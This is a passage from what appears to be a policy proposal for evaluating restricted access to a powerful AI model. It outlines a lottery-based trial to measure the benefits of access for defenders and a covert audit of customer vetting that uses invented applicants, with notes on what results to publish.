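A randomized experiment could measure the benefits of access. When a provider has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could choose by lottery who goes first. Researchers would then compare how many serious flaws each group had patched after six months, and how many machines were running the patches. Urgent cases, such as a hospital under attack, could skip the lottery.

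**An audit of vetting.** The team would send each provider a mix of genuine and invented applications. A few senior managers would know about the audit, but the reviewers would not. Anyone who passed with an invented identity would get an empty test account instead of the model. The measured pass rates would replace the made-up ones in the earlier worked example. If 10 of 100 invented applicants got through, the true rate would probably be between about 6% and 17%.

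The team should publish the pass rates but tell only the providers how the invented applicants succeeded. The audit would miss real professionals with bad intentions, because their documents are genuine. Only the misuse rates can show how many such people there are, and only if the study follows customers long enough after approval.
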